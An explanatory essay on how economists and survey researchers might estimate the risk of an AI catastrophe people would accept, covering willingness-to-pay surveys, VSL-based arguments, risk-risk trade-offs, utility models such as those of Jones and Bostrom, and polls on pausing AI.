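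The same respondents also valued systems with specific effects, and these answers look much worse. *Did the COVID-19 pandemic change the willingness to pay* (Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer, 2021) compares several versions. In the basic one, people had a 4% risk within three months of catching a virus that would leave them in bad health for a year, and the system would cut the risk to 2%. In another, the system removed the risk completely, and in a third, the virus killed anyone who caught it. The average offer in 2018 was between €20 and €23 a month in every version.

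This is scope insensitivity, which means valuing a large amount of something little more than a small amount. Paying €22 a month for a year comes to €264, which implies a VSL of only €13,200 if it cuts one person's risk of death by two percentage points. The invented household's $80,000 is therefore not unrealistically low. Respondents may not have believed that a virus had a 4% chance of killing them within three months, but if they ignored that number, they might well ignore a stated risk of extinction too.

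When the researchers repeated the survey in spring 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading through Europe, average offers rose by 30% to 40%. Living through an epidemic changed the answers much more than replacing a year of illness with immediate death in the survey question. The amount people offer to pay for AI safety might similarly depend more on recent news than on the probability in the question.

Other evidence suggests that people can think about reductions in risk more carefully. Hammitt and Tunçel (2022) asked people to choose between three ways of spreading a reduction in their risk of death over time that all raised life expectancy equally. Almost 90% ranked the three without contradicting themselves, but they disagreed about which was best, so a survey about AI should specify when the risk would fall as well as by how much.

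Government spending provides a rough check on the surveys. Chevalier (*Existential AI risk*, 2025) estimated that the United States had spent about $3 billion on defence against asteroids, and guessed that this had halved the chance of a devastating impact. That would be a reduction of about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years, or roughly 4,000 fewer expected American deaths. The spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the benchmark Jones uses.

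Chevalier considered whether people really see extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. But she pointed out that the public has trouble judging very small risks, and that countries can benefit from one another's spending without contributing. So low spending by Congress is poor evidence that Americans care little about asteroids. In a poll she cites, 60% put asteroid defence at the top of NASA's priorities, though they were not asked to pay for it.

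Economists who calculate payments from a model get far higher figures. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. In *Existential Risk and Pandemic Preparedness Spending* (2021), Houlden calculated that counting the possibility of extinction raises what society should pay to prevent pandemics by 6% to 10%. He called his work a numerical experiment because the results depend heavily on subjective estimates.

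### Do existing payments already justify more spending?

The philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments don't need a new survey to know they are spending too little on prevention. They apply the value of a statistical life (VSL) that US agencies already use to the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. Their argument doesn't depend on concern for future generations.

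They expect a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. At least five-ninths of humanity would die in the catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. With 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the range used by the US Department of Transportation, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Even if the whole benefit arrives after ten years and they discount it by 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion. They calculate that about $517 billion of this goes to Americans already alive.

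These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. Using the VSL is also safer here than in the invented AI example, because a reduction of 0.055 percentage points over a decade, or about 1 in 1,800, is similar in size to the risks for which agencies normally use it.

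But nobody has asked Americans whether they would pay for these measures, which would cost a household of 2.5 people about $300 a year. The invented household, which offered $200 a year for a reduction ten times as large, would vote against them. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the measures are worth their cost only if people value a statistical life at $4.3 million or more. On their preferred assumptions, about $600,000 is enough, which is less than the value implied by asteroid spending but far more than $80,000. Their conclusion is therefore strong if people value protection from catastrophe as they value safety at work, but weak if the low amounts people give in surveys reflect what they really want.

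The size of the reduction is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but admit that they lack the space to defend it fully.

The argument supports spending more on safety, but it does not set a limit on the risk people should accept from AI. Most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Spending $10 billion on research would cost each household very little, but delaying AI could mean years without the higher income and new medicines it might bring. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of technologies that would improve and extend their lives. To find out whether people would accept that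 loss, researchers would have to ask them about a programme that slows AI down and make clear that they would give up these benefits in exchange.

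## The case for trading one risk of death against another

Many people refuse to put a price on a life. In a risk-risk trade-off, they choose between two risks of death instead, and their answers show how bad they think one danger is compared with the other. The method suits AI because slowing it down might lead to more deaths as well as lower incomes. Much of what people hope for from AI is better medicine. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

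Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Pricing Environmental Health Risks*, gave several reasons for asking people to weigh one risk against another instead of against money. Some people can't imagine accepting a higher risk of serious illness for any amount of money, so they give alarmed answers to questions about payment. A choice between two risks isn't limited by how much money people have. Officials who dislike putting a dollar value on lives may be more willing to use a comparison with a familiar danger. Someone who dislikes gambling will dislike both options, so this attitude affects their answer less.

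### Choosing where to live

Viscusi and colleagues recruited 389 shoppers at a mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, to answer questions on a computer about chronic bronchitis, a lung disease. About 40 questions introduced the task and the severe form of the disease, which can cause lifelong breathlessness and require hospital stays and a portable oxygen tank. The program then presented pairs of places to live that differed in the yearly risks of developing bronchitis and of dying in a car crash. It described both places as safer than the person's current home, so nobody had to imagine moving somewhere more dangerous.

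The first pair of areas tested whether people understood the task. Each year, Area A had 75 cases of bronchitis and 15 road deaths per 100,000 people, while Area B had 55 and 11, so Area B was safer in both respects. About a fifth of the sample got this wrong at first, but fewer than 1% did after more explanation.

The program then raised the road deaths in Area B to 19. If people still preferred B, the program raised its bronchitis risk step by step until they found the two areas equally good. If they preferred A, the program lowered B's road deaths instead. If someone is indifferent between Area A and a version of Area B with 65 cases of bronchitis and 19 road deaths, they would accept 4 more deaths per 100,000 to avoid 10 cases of bronchitis. For them, a case of bronchitis is therefore 4/10 = 0.4 times as bad as a death.

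The median respondent rated bronchitis 0.32 times as bad as death, and the mean rating was 0.68. The top fifth rated it worse than death, and some chose the highest value the program allowed, four times as bad. Viscusi and colleagues thought some of them might sincerely prefer death to such an illness. Others may have given the road risk less weight because they believed they drove more safely than average. The same optimism could affect answers to a question about AI, because people who expect to stay healthy will see little benefit in new medicine.

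The researchers excluded about a quarter of the sample for failing at least one check for consistent answers. Around half of these people had kept choosing the same place until the last step, possibly because they had extreme preferences rather than because they were confused. Among the rest, the trade-off did not vary significantly with age, income or education, which is encouraging for a method meant to give rich and poor people an equal say.

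The survey also included questions about money, and the answers only partly support the claim that money makes the task harder. When people traded road deaths against a higher cost of living, the median VSL was $2.3 million, but a few answers implied values as high as $80 million, which raised the mean to $8.2 million, or 3.6 times the median. The mean was 2.1 times the median when people traded bronchitis against road deaths, but only 1.9 times when they traded bronchitis against the cost of living. Viscusi and colleagues acknowledged that they had not formally tested whether people find it easier to compare two risks.

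### The standard gamble

The standard gamble is a closely related method in which one option is certain. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* traces it to the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the paper's example, an interviewer might offer a patient a good breast reconstruction for certain, or a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent one and a 5% chance of a poor one. If she took the gamble, the interviewer would lower the chance of the excellent result to 90%, and keep lowering it until she preferred the certain option.

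*Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index* used death as the bad outcome. Patients imagined living in poor health for the rest of their lives, then chose from a menu the highest risk of death they would accept in exchange for full health. Death was labelled "failure" on the menu. Patients could also say they would take a treatment that was certain to fail, which would mean they considered such a life worse than death.

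A standard gamble about AI would present life without AI as the safe option. But people without AI still die of cancer and heart disease, and a respondent may forget this when only one option includes a risk of death. A risk-risk question gives the chance of dying for both options.

### A break-even risk for each age

Suppose a person has a 10% chance of dying in the next ten years, and AI would immediately bring a medicine that halves it. Developing AI also carries a probability p of a catastrophe that kills everyone at the start of the decade. (The figures in this example and those that follow are invented.) Without AI, the person survives the decade with probability 0.90. With AI, they have to survive the catastrophe and then the remaining 5% risk. The two chances of survival are equal when

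(1 − p) × 0.95 = 0.90

This gives p = 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. For someone with only a 1% chance of dying in the decade, the same medicine justifies a risk of about 0.5%. In a rich country, the first person's chance of dying is roughly that of a 60-year-old, and the second's is roughly that of a 30-year-old. Two people with the same goal of being alive in ten years could therefore differ tenfold in the risk they would accept.

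If the 60-year-old accepts at most a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, they must care about more than surviving. At that risk, AI lowers their chance of an ordinary death by about 5 percentage points and adds a 0.5-point chance of dying in a catastrophe. For these to balance, they must consider a death in the catastrophe about ten times as bad as an ordinary death. The last column of the table applies this weight to other people.

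| Chance of dying in the decade without AI | Break-even risk if all deaths count equally | Break-even risk if a catastrophe death counts ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 17.6% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 4.2% |

Someone with an advanced illness might be in the bottom row. On survival alone, they should accept a two-in-three chance that everyone dies.

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths barely changes the result, even though a 30-year-old would lose many more years than a 60-year-old. The years each person could lose in the catastrophe are nearly the same years that the medicine could save. *Can AI Do Formal Demography?* (2026) shows that removing a fixed share of everyone's risk of death usually saves the most lives and the most years of life among the oldest. This holds if the benefit comes at once and the people saved then face ordinary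 death rates.

A medicine that worked for life would not meet that condition, and it would help the young much more. Adult death rates double with roughly every seven or eight years of age, so halving them permanently would give people the death rates of someone about seven years younger. A 30-year-old with 50 years left might gain 7 more, which makes the break-even risk 7/57, or 12%. A 60-year-old with 24 years left might gain 6, which makes it 6/30, or 20%. The young person's figure rises from 0.5% to 12% because the calculation now covers a lifetime instead of a decade. Bostrom's model is based on life expectancy, so it also covers a lifetime.

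Caring about relatives also narrows the gap between the risks that older and younger people would accept. Suppose the 60-year-old has two children aged 30 and values their survival as much as their own. The medicine does little for the children, but the catastrophe would kill them too, so the 60-year-old's break-even risk over the decade drops from 5.3% to 2.0%. If a 30-year-old cares equally about two parents aged 60, the 30-year-old's break-even risk rises from 0.5% to 3.6%. If someone cares equally about everyone alive, their own age makes no difference. About 7% of the world's population dies in a decade, so halving those deaths would justify a risk between 3% and 4%.

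People who care mostly about themselves would still disagree. In *Saying the quiet part out loud*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author wanted advanced AI to arrive as late as it could while still saving them and the people close to them. They pointed out that the right amount of risk would then depend on life expectancy, and that age groups would have to negotiate over who would not be saved. A commenter replied that AI was already so close that most people could improve their own odds more by making it safer than by speeding it up.

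### Do older and sicker people accept more risk?

Researchers do not appear to have surveyed people of different ages on whether they would accept a stated risk of catastrophe in exchange for life-saving AI medicine. The indirect evidence from medical studies is mixed.

People close to death seem willing to take large risks. In *Willingness to participate in HIV research at the end of life (EOL)*, 71% of respondents with HIV and 41% of those without it said that if they had less than six months to live, they would try an experimental and probably high-risk treatment to help find a cure. However, the question combined having little to lose with wanting to help others, and comparing the two groups doesn't show how many would have agreed if they had decades left to live.

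Older patients are not always more willing to accept risk. In *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, the study of blood cancer patients, older people without a college degree were more likely to keep the risk of dying from treatment as low as possible, while younger people with a degree were more likely to accept risk in exchange for benefit. Since the groups differed in both age and education, it is hard to tell which mattered.

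*Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* surveyed 307 people with an irregular heartbeat in China, Taiwan and South Korea. Those aged 56 or over placed more value than younger people on reducing their risk of death in the next three years, and those with other illnesses placed less value on it. If older people care more about avoiding death, they should put more value on medicine from AI, but also on avoiding death in a catastrophe. The two effects could cancel out, so we can't conclude from this that older people would accept more AI risk. The prediction that p* rises with age comes from the size of the benefit, and it would need to be tested directly in a survey about AI.

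### Other explanations for a low answer

In the calculation above, the 60-year-old's answer was low because the catastrophe counted as ten times as bad as an ordinary death. Doubt about the medicine could produce almost the same answer. If the person thinks the medicine has only a one-in-ten chance of arriving, the expected chance of surviving the decade without a catastrophe is 90.5% instead of 95%. The break-even risk is then about 0.55%, even if every death counts equally.

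To get people to accept the stated risks, Viscusi and colleagues asked about their smoking and driving and told them the figures were based on their answers. Everyone actually saw the same figures, and the researchers corrected this at the end of the interview. It would be harder to make an AI cure believable, but researchers could leave out the cure and ask whether someone would rather have an extra 1% chance of dying of cancer in the next decade or an extra 0.1% chance of dying with everyone else. Varying the second number until the person is indifferent would show how much worse they consider the catastrophe.

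Such a question must also say when the deaths would happen. In *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* (2016), McDonald, Chilton and colleagues asked 157 residents of Newcastle, England, aged 30 to 50, ten risk-risk questions. On average, they considered a risk of dying of cancer the year after next about 22 times as bad as the same risk of dying of it in ten years. Dying eight years earlier could not explain a ratio this large for people in middle age. If the 60-year-old feels the same way, and the catastrophe would come in two years while the medicine would prevent deaths in ten years, the break-even risk falls from 5.3% to about 0.2%.

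This dislike of early death would also make a lifelong medicine worth less to a 30-year-old, whose extra years are half a century away. But the respondents did not treat delay consistently. When the later death came in 25 years instead of ten, the ratio rose only from 22 to 26, and more than half gave the same answer to both questions.

The manner of death matters too. McDonald and colleagues found that people rated death from cancer after a year of illness as nine or ten times as bad as a fatal road accident on the same date. The difference disappeared when both deaths followed two weeks of illness or less, so the word "cancer" alone did not make a death seem worse. *A Reference Lottery Metric for Valuing Health* used the method of Viscusi and colleagues to compare lymphoma with road deaths, and McDonald and colleagues report that it found no significant difference for fatal cases. Death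 in a quick catastrophe might therefore seem less bad than a slow death from disease, which would raise p*. If an interviewer doesn't specify how people would die, respondents have to imagine it.

### When everyone dies together

Critics can object that a death in an AI catastrophe is a different kind of loss, because it comes with the deaths of everyone else. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives an evolutionary reason for people to feel this way. A person's relatives can live on and have children after that person dies, but not after a catastrophe that kills everyone. Natural selection should therefore make people more averse to a shared risk than to an equal risk that each person runs separately.

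Defenders can reply that the method is supposed to measure this. If the survey has ruled out doubts about the medicine and differences in timing, a weight of ten shows how much people care about the rest of humanity. For comparison, *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) suggested that dread and lack of control might double the value of preventing deaths from terrorism. A weight of two would reduce the 60-year-old's break-even risk only to 2.6%, so a much lower answer would need a further explanation, such as the loss of descendants.

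Some people care much more about their descendants than about their own survival. One LessWrong commenter wrote that most decent people would give their lives to prevent the extinction of their civilisation, and that every future generation was at stake. Another, Matthew Barnett, replied that people's distant descendants may have very different values even if the first powerful AI systems are safe. In that case, he argued, preventing an AI catastrophe might only delay the loss of a future that people today would recognise as theirs, so preventing it would be closer in value to curing ageing for people already alive. Respondents who agreed with Barnett would treat a death in an AI catastrophe more like an ordinary death. Those who agreed with the first commenter might accept almost no risk of catastrophe in exchange for any medicine.

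### Refusing to trade

Some people refuse a trade even when it doesn't involve money. In *Patient preferences in the benefit–risk assessment of atopic dermatitis treatments in China*, 56% of people with eczema refused even a risk below 0.1% of a severe side effect, such as a malignant tumour, in exchange for near-complete recovery. At a risk between 0.1% and 1%, 68% refused. Many may have found their eczema bearable. But refusals rose by only 12 percentage points when the risk became up to ten times as large, which suggests some people were reacting more to the word "tumour" than to the number.

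A few Newcastle respondents gave answers that were even harder to believe. To avoid adding 50 in 60 million to their risk of the death they feared more, they would have added 50 million in 60 million, an 83% chance, to their risk of the other. McDonald and colleagues excluded answers implying that one kind of death was at least 600,000 times as bad as another. They had already redesigned the questions after early volunteers struggled with them, and had drawn a pie chart showing how much each choice raised a person's total risk of dying.

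Outright refusal was less common. Only about 3% of the Newcastle respondents gave a protest answer to all ten questions. McDonald and colleagues counted an answer as a protest if the person said that no increase in one risk would make them switch to the other. Defenders of the method can also point out that nobody can avoid both dangers, since a person who accepts no risk of catastrophe chooses to let the diseases continue. An interviewer can ask whether that person would still refuse if the medicine prevented every death in the next ten years, including deaths in their own family.

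## The case for calculating the answer from a model of utility

Nobody has had to choose between ordinary life and a gamble on human extinction, so people who answer a survey about it have no experience to draw on. People make mistakes even on simpler survey questions. Some of the HIV patients named a limit that contradicted what they had just said, and European households offered about as much to avoid a year of illness as to avoid death.

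Economists can instead calculate p* from choices that people make regularly and have to live with, such as whether to take a dangerous job for higher pay. They use these choices to score each possible future in the formula for p*. The result is the risk a person would accept if they treated AI consistently with smaller dangers.

A calculation also makes it easier to see why two people disagree. Survey respondents who answer 1% and 20% may not know why they differ, but economists can compare the assumptions in their models line by line. They can find mistakes the same way. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model to allow for pauses in AI development, and later corrected a coding error that had made him miss cases in which a pause was best.

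### What extra money is worth

One of the two things Jones needs to know about people is how much they value a year of life. He divides a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, which makes each year worth $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

The other is the risk aversion coefficient, γ, which describes how fast the value of extra consumption falls as a person gets richer. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. The utility of a year is

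u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

or ū + log c when γ is exactly 1. Here c is yearly consumption, with today's average set to 1, and death scores zero. The constant ū makes a year of life worth six years of consumption at today's average.

With γ = 2, ū is 7 and the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. A year at today's average consumption scores 6. Doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5 and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, but no level of consumption can raise it to 7. Someone choosing between today's consumption forever and a chance of unlimited wealth would therefore have a p* of 1 − 6/7, or 14%. With γ = 1, utility has no ceiling. Every tenfold increase in consumption adds 2.3 points, so a large enough fortune could justify almost any risk.

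### Trading growth against extinction

In the simpler of his two models, Jones assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. He also assumes that each year of using AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, a figure he describes as made up. People in the model choose how many years to use AI.

Each additional year of AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% chance that they lose everything. The risk is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than 10% / 1% = 10 years of consumption. A year of life is worth six years of consumption at first, and its value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. They should stop using AI when that value reaches ten years of consumption.

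If γ is 1, a year of life is worth 6 + log c years of consumption. People stop when this reaches ten, which happens when log c is 4 and they are 55 times as rich as today. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, which reaches ten when people are only 57% richer than today. They stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, they stop after about two and a half years, with a 2% chance.

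These are the total risks people would run under the best plan, which differ slightly from p*, the highest risk they would accept in a single gamble. With γ = 1, p* for becoming 55 times richer is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should never start, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3, because an extra year is worth taking only while a year of life is worth less than five years of consumption, and it is already worth six.

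The other model gives p* directly. In it, AI poses a single immediate risk of killing everyone, and if they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Jones adds up the utility of all future years, but counts each year 2% less than the one before. Half of that reduction reflects a 1% yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, and the other half discounts the future.

With γ = 2, a score of 7 in every year would add up to 7 / 0.02 = 350. The actual total is lower because utility falls short of 7 by 1/c each year, but the shortfall shrinks as people get richer. Without AI it adds up to 1 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 25, and with AI to 1 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3. Life without AI is therefore worth 325 and life with AI 341.7, so

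p* = 1 − 325 / 341.7 = 4.9%

The figure is low because ordinary growth would bring people close to the ceiling anyway, and AI only gets them there sooner. The figure also depends on how rich people are to begin with. By the same formula, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a 10% risk, and someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 2.4%.

The table gives p* for different benefits. The last column does not appear in Jones's paper, but it follows from his formula.

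| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Half the death rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 26% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 25% |

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar conclusion about wealth in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their best case, a benevolent AI runs a fully automated economy that grows as fast as computing hardware, historically 20–30% a year. In their worst cases, an AI with other goals takes over and humanity dies out, either immediately or later. If nobody can reduce the risk to zero, a planner acting for everyone would often prefer not to build the AI. Growiec and Prettner find that this changes only if utility has no ceiling. Their result and Jones's both depend on a ceiling on utility, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

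### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving the death rate raises p* to about 25% whatever γ is. An extra year of life is worth as much to a rich person as the years they already have, so it doesn't lose value the way extra money does. In Jones's model, a 1% yearly chance of dying gives people an average of 100 more years of life, and halving that chance gives them 200. With his discount for the future, these count as 50 and 66.7 years. That gain alone justifies a risk of 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%.

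But this benefit is much larger than halving real death rates would bring. Real death rates rise steeply with age, so halving them for life justified a risk of only about 12% for the 30-year-old in the earlier example, even without discounting. Jones acknowledges that doubling life expectancy is a large change. His 25% therefore applies to an AI that slows ageing itself, not to one that only cures some of the diseases of old age.

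p* also depends on how much people discount the future. When Jones lowers the discount enough, p* for unlimited wealth with γ = 2 falls from 7% to 3%, because people give more weight to the future they could lose. If AI also halves the death rate, p* rises to 91%. However, this last figure is the risk that a planner would accept when adding up the welfare of a growing population, including people not yet born, rather than the risk that an individual would take for their own sake.

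### From acceptable risk to a safety budget

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, assumes that AI will be built and uses the same value of life to calculate how much people should pay to make it safer. At $10 million a life, each person should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could spread this out by paying 5–10% of their income each year.

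Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. The comparison makes large sums seem less outlandish, but it doesn't confirm the figure of $10 million per life. Yearly GDP per head in the United States is about $85,000, and 4% of that is $3,400. This implies a value of $1.1 million per life if giving up that amount removed the whole 0.3% risk, or $11 million if it removed a tenth of the risk. Jones also says there is little reason to think the 4% was the right amount.

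The best safety budget also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction that arrives in ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5%, or if a life is valued at $5 million, the best level of spending falls to 8.3%.

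Jones also drew the uncertain assumptions at random from wide ranges, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The recommended budget averaged above 8% of GDP and was at least 1% in most cases. Spending nothing was best in some cases, mainly when the risk was low and the money did little to reduce it. All of these budgets leave out the welfare of future generations, so people who care about their descendants should spend more.

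### Counting years of life

Bostrom starts with a model that leaves out income and counts only years of life. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone immediately, people can expect to live longer with it than without it as long as

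(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. This threshold comes from the formula for p*, with years of life as the measure of utility. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 66.7%.

In reply to a critic, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to read the calculation as showing that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%. It compares launching now with never launching, and it treats a person's thousandth year as no less valuable than their fiftieth.

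His later models allow people to wait while researchers make the technology safer. The average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of waiting. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. Once the risk falls to 19%, waiting is no longer worthwhile. Another year's work would lower the risk by 1.9 percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would otherwise have survived the launch and benefited from it.

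The next table gives the highest risk, calculated from Bostrom's formulas, at which launching immediately is better than waiting. The last column adds a 3% yearly discount on future years of life.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Threshold without discounting | Threshold with a 3% discount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 44% |
| 1% | 69% | 37% |
| 10% | 19% | 15% |
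| 50% | 3% | 3% |

Fast safety progress lowers the threshold from 97% to 3%, even though people's values are the same in every row. If a survey question about launching superintelligence doesn't specify how much safer a launch would be in a year, it omits information that could change the answer thirtyfold.

Discounting lowers the threshold because most of the extra years lie centuries away. Someone may also value each extra year less the more years they already have. Bostrom models this with a second γ, applied to years of life instead of consumption, which he sets at 0.26 based on studies in health economics. A life of 1,400 years is then about 14 times as good as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. On its own, this lowers the threshold only from 97% to 93%.

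A γ of 0.26 may be too low. Bostrom says few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. People with this γ would also refuse it, but they would accept the same gamble if the chance of death were 40%. A survey could easily test whether most people would accept that.

Bostrom's fuller example combines the 3% discount, the γ of 0.26 and a future life twice as good as today's. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best plan is to wait 8.4 years and launch at a risk of about 21%. If it removes half each year, the best wait is 3.6 years, and the risk at launch is about 4%.

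He also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Medical advances made without superintelligence would make longer delays worthwhile. If people were confident that such advances would slow ageing by 90% within five years, they would expect fewer deaths during a 50-year wait than they now expect during a ten-year one.

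### What people care about besides their own survival

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today and mostly counts their well-being instead of what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Häggström expects that an ordinary person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

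Bostrom considers people's concern for their younger and older relatives but thinks the two roughly cancel out. Concern for people not yet born is not offset in this way, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a delay cannot kill them.

Even a modest concern for future generations makes a large difference to the risk people would accept. In one version of Bostrom's model, without discounting, the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. People who care only about their own years of life would launch after about nine years, at a risk of 19%. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely could wait about 20 years, until the risk was 6%.

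In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish people should accept even more risk, because they have less to lose. An individual will almost certainly die within a century, whereas humanity could last far longer.

In the discussion under Bostrom's paper, one critic argued that counting only the welfare of existing people settles the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that working out what a moral view implies is useful even if the view is only part of the truth. His earlier papers had done this for a view that gives future generations enormous weight. He added that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. The critic accepted this, but said that caring less about future people is very different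 from not minding if they never exist.

Bostrom also considers the view that a life is complete after about 70 years, so that further years add little. On this view, superintelligence would offer much less, and the young would have the most to lose from an early launch. He suspects that people find this view plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness. Even so, more than two-thirds of the hospital patients aged 80 and over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. They evidently still wanted more time, though this doesn't show that they would want another thousand years.

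The remaining disagreement is about what to do when a calculation conflicts with a person's own answer. Suppose the calculation gives a p* of 20%, but the person says 0.1%. Bostrom notes that people can misunderstand their own interests, or adjust what they say to sound respectable. Häggström considers it paternalism to override their stated wishes for these reasons, and wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. An interviewer could instead show people the calculation and ask which step they reject. If someone replies that they want humanity to go on without them, they have identified something missing from the model. People who had forgotten that they will die anyway may change their answer.

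### How far to trust γ

When the benefit is money, the answer depends mainly on γ. Raising γ from 1 to 3 cuts p* for 10% growth from 35% to 1.9%, a factor of 18, and cuts p* for unlimited wealth by a factor of 36. Raising γ only to 1.5 cuts p* for 10% growth to 10%. Economists commonly use all of these values of γ.

Jones uses values of γ that are standard in macroeconomics. Economists estimate γ from how people save, invest and buy insurance, where consumption typically changes by a small fraction. The calculation for AI applies the same number to people who become 55 times richer. Nobody has observed how much people would value a gain that large, and γ might not stay constant as they get richer. The value of a year of life is also extrapolated, because it comes from a VSL, which is valid only for small risks.

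Wage data offer a partial check on γ. In Jones's utility function, a 10% rise in income raises the VSL by about 12% if γ is 1, 23% if it is 2 and 35% if it is 3. If the VSL rose only in proportion to income, γ would be about 0.83, and p* for 10% growth would be 80%. An economist who estimates the value of life from workers' choices but uses a γ of 2 or 3 should therefore show that the extra pay workers demand for the same risk rises faster than their income.

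Economists also rely on intuitions about extreme gambles. With γ at 1 or below, people in Jones's model would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited wealth. Jones calls this unappealing and notes that most economists use a higher γ anyway. But if his reaction to a gamble with everyone's life is a good reason to doubt a value of γ, other people's reactions are evidence too, and surveys are the way to collect them.

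Researchers could combine the two methods by asking each person about γ and p* in the same survey. They might ask about a job with an even chance of doubling the person's income for life or cutting it by some fraction. Someone with a γ of 1 would risk a cut of up to a half, someone with a γ of 2 up to a third, and someone with a γ of 3 up to about a quarter. If people who refuse the larger cuts also name a lower p* for an AI that only makes them richer, their answers fit the model. If the answers to the two questions are unrelated, either people are not thinking about the AI gamble as the model assumes, or at least one question does not measure what it should.

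## The case for relying on polls about slowing or pausing AI

Few people have weighed the risk of human extinction against a higher income, but many have an opinion about whether AI companies should slow down, and a pollster can ask for it in one sentence. Respondents only have to judge a policy, as voters do in a referendum. They don't have to distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, or imagine paying a tax for a safety programme they may not believe in.

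Polls about slowing or pausing AI also reach people more typical of the public. The forum poll that asked directly for an acceptable risk from AI had at most seven respondents, all volunteers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. NORC selects the members of its panel at random, so people cannot join just because they feel strongly about AI. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

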